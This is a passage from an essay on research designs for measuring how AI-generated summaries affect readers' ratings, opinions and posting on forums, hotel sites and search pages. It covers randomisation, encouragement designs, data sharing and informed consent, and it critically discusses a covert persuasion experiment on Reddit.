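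| Share of later posters who read the summary | Largest rise after a positive summary | Largest fall after a negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.2 |

A rise of 0.8 would be very large, since the average summary scored only 0.65 higher than the average post. If 5% of posters had read the summary and copied its tone completely, the average post would have become only about 0.03 more positive, which the study could not have ruled out. If half of them had read it, the same data would be good evidence against a large effect on the people who read it.

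This dilution affects any study that lacks data on who saw the summaries. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared the English Wikipedia with the German and French editions after Google launched its summaries in the United States. Many readers of the English edition live outside the United States, and Google showed summaries for only some searches, so according to the paper, its estimates probably understate the effect on searches that did produce a summary.

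Even a precise estimate of zero effect on Weibo would not apply to people who read without posting, whose views may be less firm than posters' views. Tone is also a poor guide to opinion. "Lovely, we can finally walk to the café" and "It's a disgrace that this took ten years" could both come from supporters of closing Market Street, but a sentiment model would probably score the first as positive and the second as negative.

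### Hotel ratings and expectations

Pairing platform data with an experiment can make up for the data's weaknesses. Yujie Wang, Ziqiong Zhang and colleagues did this in a study of Ctrip, a Chinese travel site, published in *Tourism Management* in August 2026. Nordqvist reports in *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier* (2026) that Ctrip began adding AI summaries to hotel pages in late 2023, at different times in different cities. The researchers compared reviews in five cities, using hotels that did not yet have the feature as the comparison group. After the summaries appeared, guests' ratings fell and became more varied.

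In the experiment, people who read positively slanted summaries expected a better trip. The summaries had little effect on what they expected of objective features, such as the hotel's distance from other places. The researchers suggest that glowing summaries raise hopes that the stay then fails to meet. The researchers needed the rollout to show that real ratings changed, and the experiment to point to expectations as the reason.

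A gap remains between the two halves because the rollout data covered ratings, while the experiment measured expectations. The ratings could also have fallen because different guests were writing reviews. Nordqvist mentions another study in which the number of new TripAdvisor reviews of Singapore hotels fell by 27.5% after summaries were introduced, with a bigger drop among favourable reviews.

Suppose 80 guests give a hotel five stars and 20 give it two, an average of 4.4. If a quarter of the five-star guests stop writing reviews, the average falls to 4.25 and the standard deviation rises from 1.2 to 1.3. This reproduces both Ctrip findings without any guest being less satisfied. The mix of reviewers can also shift the other way, since Cheng and colleagues found that mainly strongly negative reviews disappeared. Surveying a random sample of guests, whether or not they had written a review,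 would help to show whether satisfaction or only the mix of reviewers had changed.

A forum could combine methods in the same way. It could introduce summaries in some sections before others and also run an experiment in which volunteers read summaries of the same threads. Asking forum readers and volunteers the same questions about knowledge and opinion would avoid the gap in the hotel study.

### Letting chance choose the summary

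A platform willing to cooperate can randomise what people see instead of relying on a rollout, and many platforms already do. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) describes a three-week test covering 493,208 products on a large shopping site. One version of the product page had an AI summary above the reviews. The summaries raised the rate at which visitors added products to their basket by 0.3%. Semafor reported that The New York Times had quietly given a small group of visitors a search page with AI summaries of its journalism.

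A forum could use the same technique to compare two accurate summaries instead of a summary and a blank space, and could ask readers what they know and think instead of counting sales. Lee and colleagues recommend a similar approach for search, which varies the answer but keeps the question and source articles the same. Because a live thread keeps growing, the forum would have to update both summaries at the same time and check each new pair for accuracy.

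The site also has to decide whether to randomise readers or whole threads, because commenters influence one another. Suppose summary A makes its readers 4 points more favourable to the closure than summary B does, and comments by A's readers make everyone who sees them 2 points more favourable than comments by B's readers would. If half the readers of a thread see A and half see B, both halves read the same comments, and the measured gap is 4 points. If everyone on a thread sees the same summary, with A on some threads and B on others, the gap is 6 points.

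The 4-point figure measures a summary's effect on one reader, while the 6-point figure is closer to the effect of adopting A across the whole site. If the same people read many threads, the site may have to randomise whole communities, because readers of an A thread would otherwise carry its influence into a B thread.

Randomising threads takes more people than randomising individual readers, because readers of the same thread tend to have similar opinions. The usual formula multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people surveyed per thread and *ρ* is the correlation between their opinions. With 50 people per thread and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so 2,500 readers provide about as much information as 725 independent ones. It is usually better to survey fewer people per thread across many more threads.

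### Prompting some readers to open it

When a summary is collapsed, as on Weibo, the readers who open it differ from those who don't. They may be more curious or have less time. Forcing readers to open it would be unrealistic, but the site can encourage a random half of them to do so, for example by showing them a small "Read the summary" banner.

Suppose 40% of the people who get the banner open the summary, compared with 10% of the others, and average support for the closure is 51.2 in the banner group and 50.0 in the other. The banner led an extra 30% of people to open the summary and raised average support by 1.2 points, so the summary moved those people by an average of 1.2/0.30, or 4 points. This calculation is valid only if the banner has no other effect on opinion and doesn't put anyone off opening the summary.

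The 4 points apply only to people who open a summary because the banner prompted them. Readers who would have opened it anyway may react differently. A weak prompt is also nearly useless. If the banner raised the opening rate from 10% to 12%, the researchers would have to divide the difference between the groups by 0.02, which would multiply any chance part of that difference by 50.

The summary's position might be a stronger prompt. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, only summaries at the top of Google's page reduced clicks. But Google chose where each summary went, so the searches with summaries lower down may have differed in other ways. A forum could test the effect of position in threads by placing the same summary above the comments for some readers and below them for others.

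### Surveys, logs and months of reading

The site has to ask readers what they know or believe, because clicks and posts don't show this. It could send a short survey to a random sample of the people assigned to each summary, then link their answers to a log of what appeared on their screens. Agarwal and Sen linked a survey to browsing records in this way. They found that removing the summaries changed people's clicks considerably but not how they rated their search experience, so a survey of satisfaction alone would have missed the effect.

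The sample should include people who scrolled past the summary. A log can record that a summary was on the screen for eight seconds, but not whether anyone read it. Asking people whether they noticed the summary would help researchers judge how much those who didn't read it dilute the measured effect.

To measure the effect of repeated exposure, the site would need to keep people in the same group for months. One group could always get an accurate summary that leads with the case for change, another could always get an accurate summary that leads with the objections, and a third could get either at random each time. If the first two groups' opinions differ no more after six months than after one thread, the influence is not accumulating. The random group would show whether mixed slants cancel out. The site should assign groups by account rather than by browser, because someone who reads on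 a phone and a laptop could otherwise end up in two groups.

### What platforms would have to share

The Weibo researchers collected their data from public pages, so they had to count a hashtag as having a summary if their software could retrieve one. They had no record of who had opened the summary. If the company had given them the share of later posters who had opened it, they would have known which row of the dilution table applied.

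A proper test would need rather more:

- the text of each summary, with the times when it was on the page
- the comments the software used and the order in which readers saw the thread
- the version assigned to each reader or thread
- whether the summary appeared on a reader's screen, whether they opened it, and what they read next

Researchers can do all of this without knowing users' names. A platform could replace account names with random codes, or let researchers run their analysis on its computers and take away only the totals.

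Researchers can also run experiments without the platform's cooperation. A browser extension like the one Agarwal and Sen built could replace summary A with summary B on a forum's pages for volunteers who had agreed to it. But an extension can't change what a whole community sees, and Agarwal and Sen's worked only in desktop Chrome, with paid volunteers.

### What readers have agreed to

*Can AI Change Your View?* describes an experiment on people who did not know they were in a study. It ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted AI-written replies from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. For some replies, another model first guessed the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. The University of Zurich's ethics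 committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the community once it was over.

Between 9% and 18% of the AI replies changed the poster's mind, depending on the version, compared with 3% of human comments. Secrecy made the setting realistic, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because the rest were later deleted. If none of the posters who deleted their posts had been persuaded, a success rate of 17% would fall to about 8%. The human comments used for comparison were also not part of the random assignment.

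Members of this community had asked people to challenge their views, but they had not agreed to argue with software or to have it profile them. Telling them afterwards gave them no chance to refuse. The researchers report that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the replies. This is evidence that the replies were convincing, but it doesn't show that users would have accepted the experiment.

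Secrecy of this kind is often unnecessary, because people can agree to a study without knowing which version they will see. Participants in the Google experiment knew that researchers were recording their browsing, yet over 95% of both main groups noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. A visible change is harder to manage. In a third group, whose searches the extension sent to Google's conversational AI, participants dropped out far more often, and many tried to get around the redirection.

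Comparing two accurate, labelled summaries is much less intrusive than using disguised accounts, since the forum has to show some summary anyway. The comparison could still shift opinion before a local vote, so the forum should not run it on an issue that is about to be decided. It should announce the test, get the moderators' agreement, and ask separately for permission to link survey answers to reading logs. Deliberately one-sided summaries should be tested only in experiments where each participant has agreed to take part, and the same probably applies to six months of summaries that all lean the same way.

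Members should be able to opt out before the site assigns them a version of the summary, so that disliking that version doesn't affect who takes part. They should also be able to withdraw later, and the researchers should report how many people left each group.
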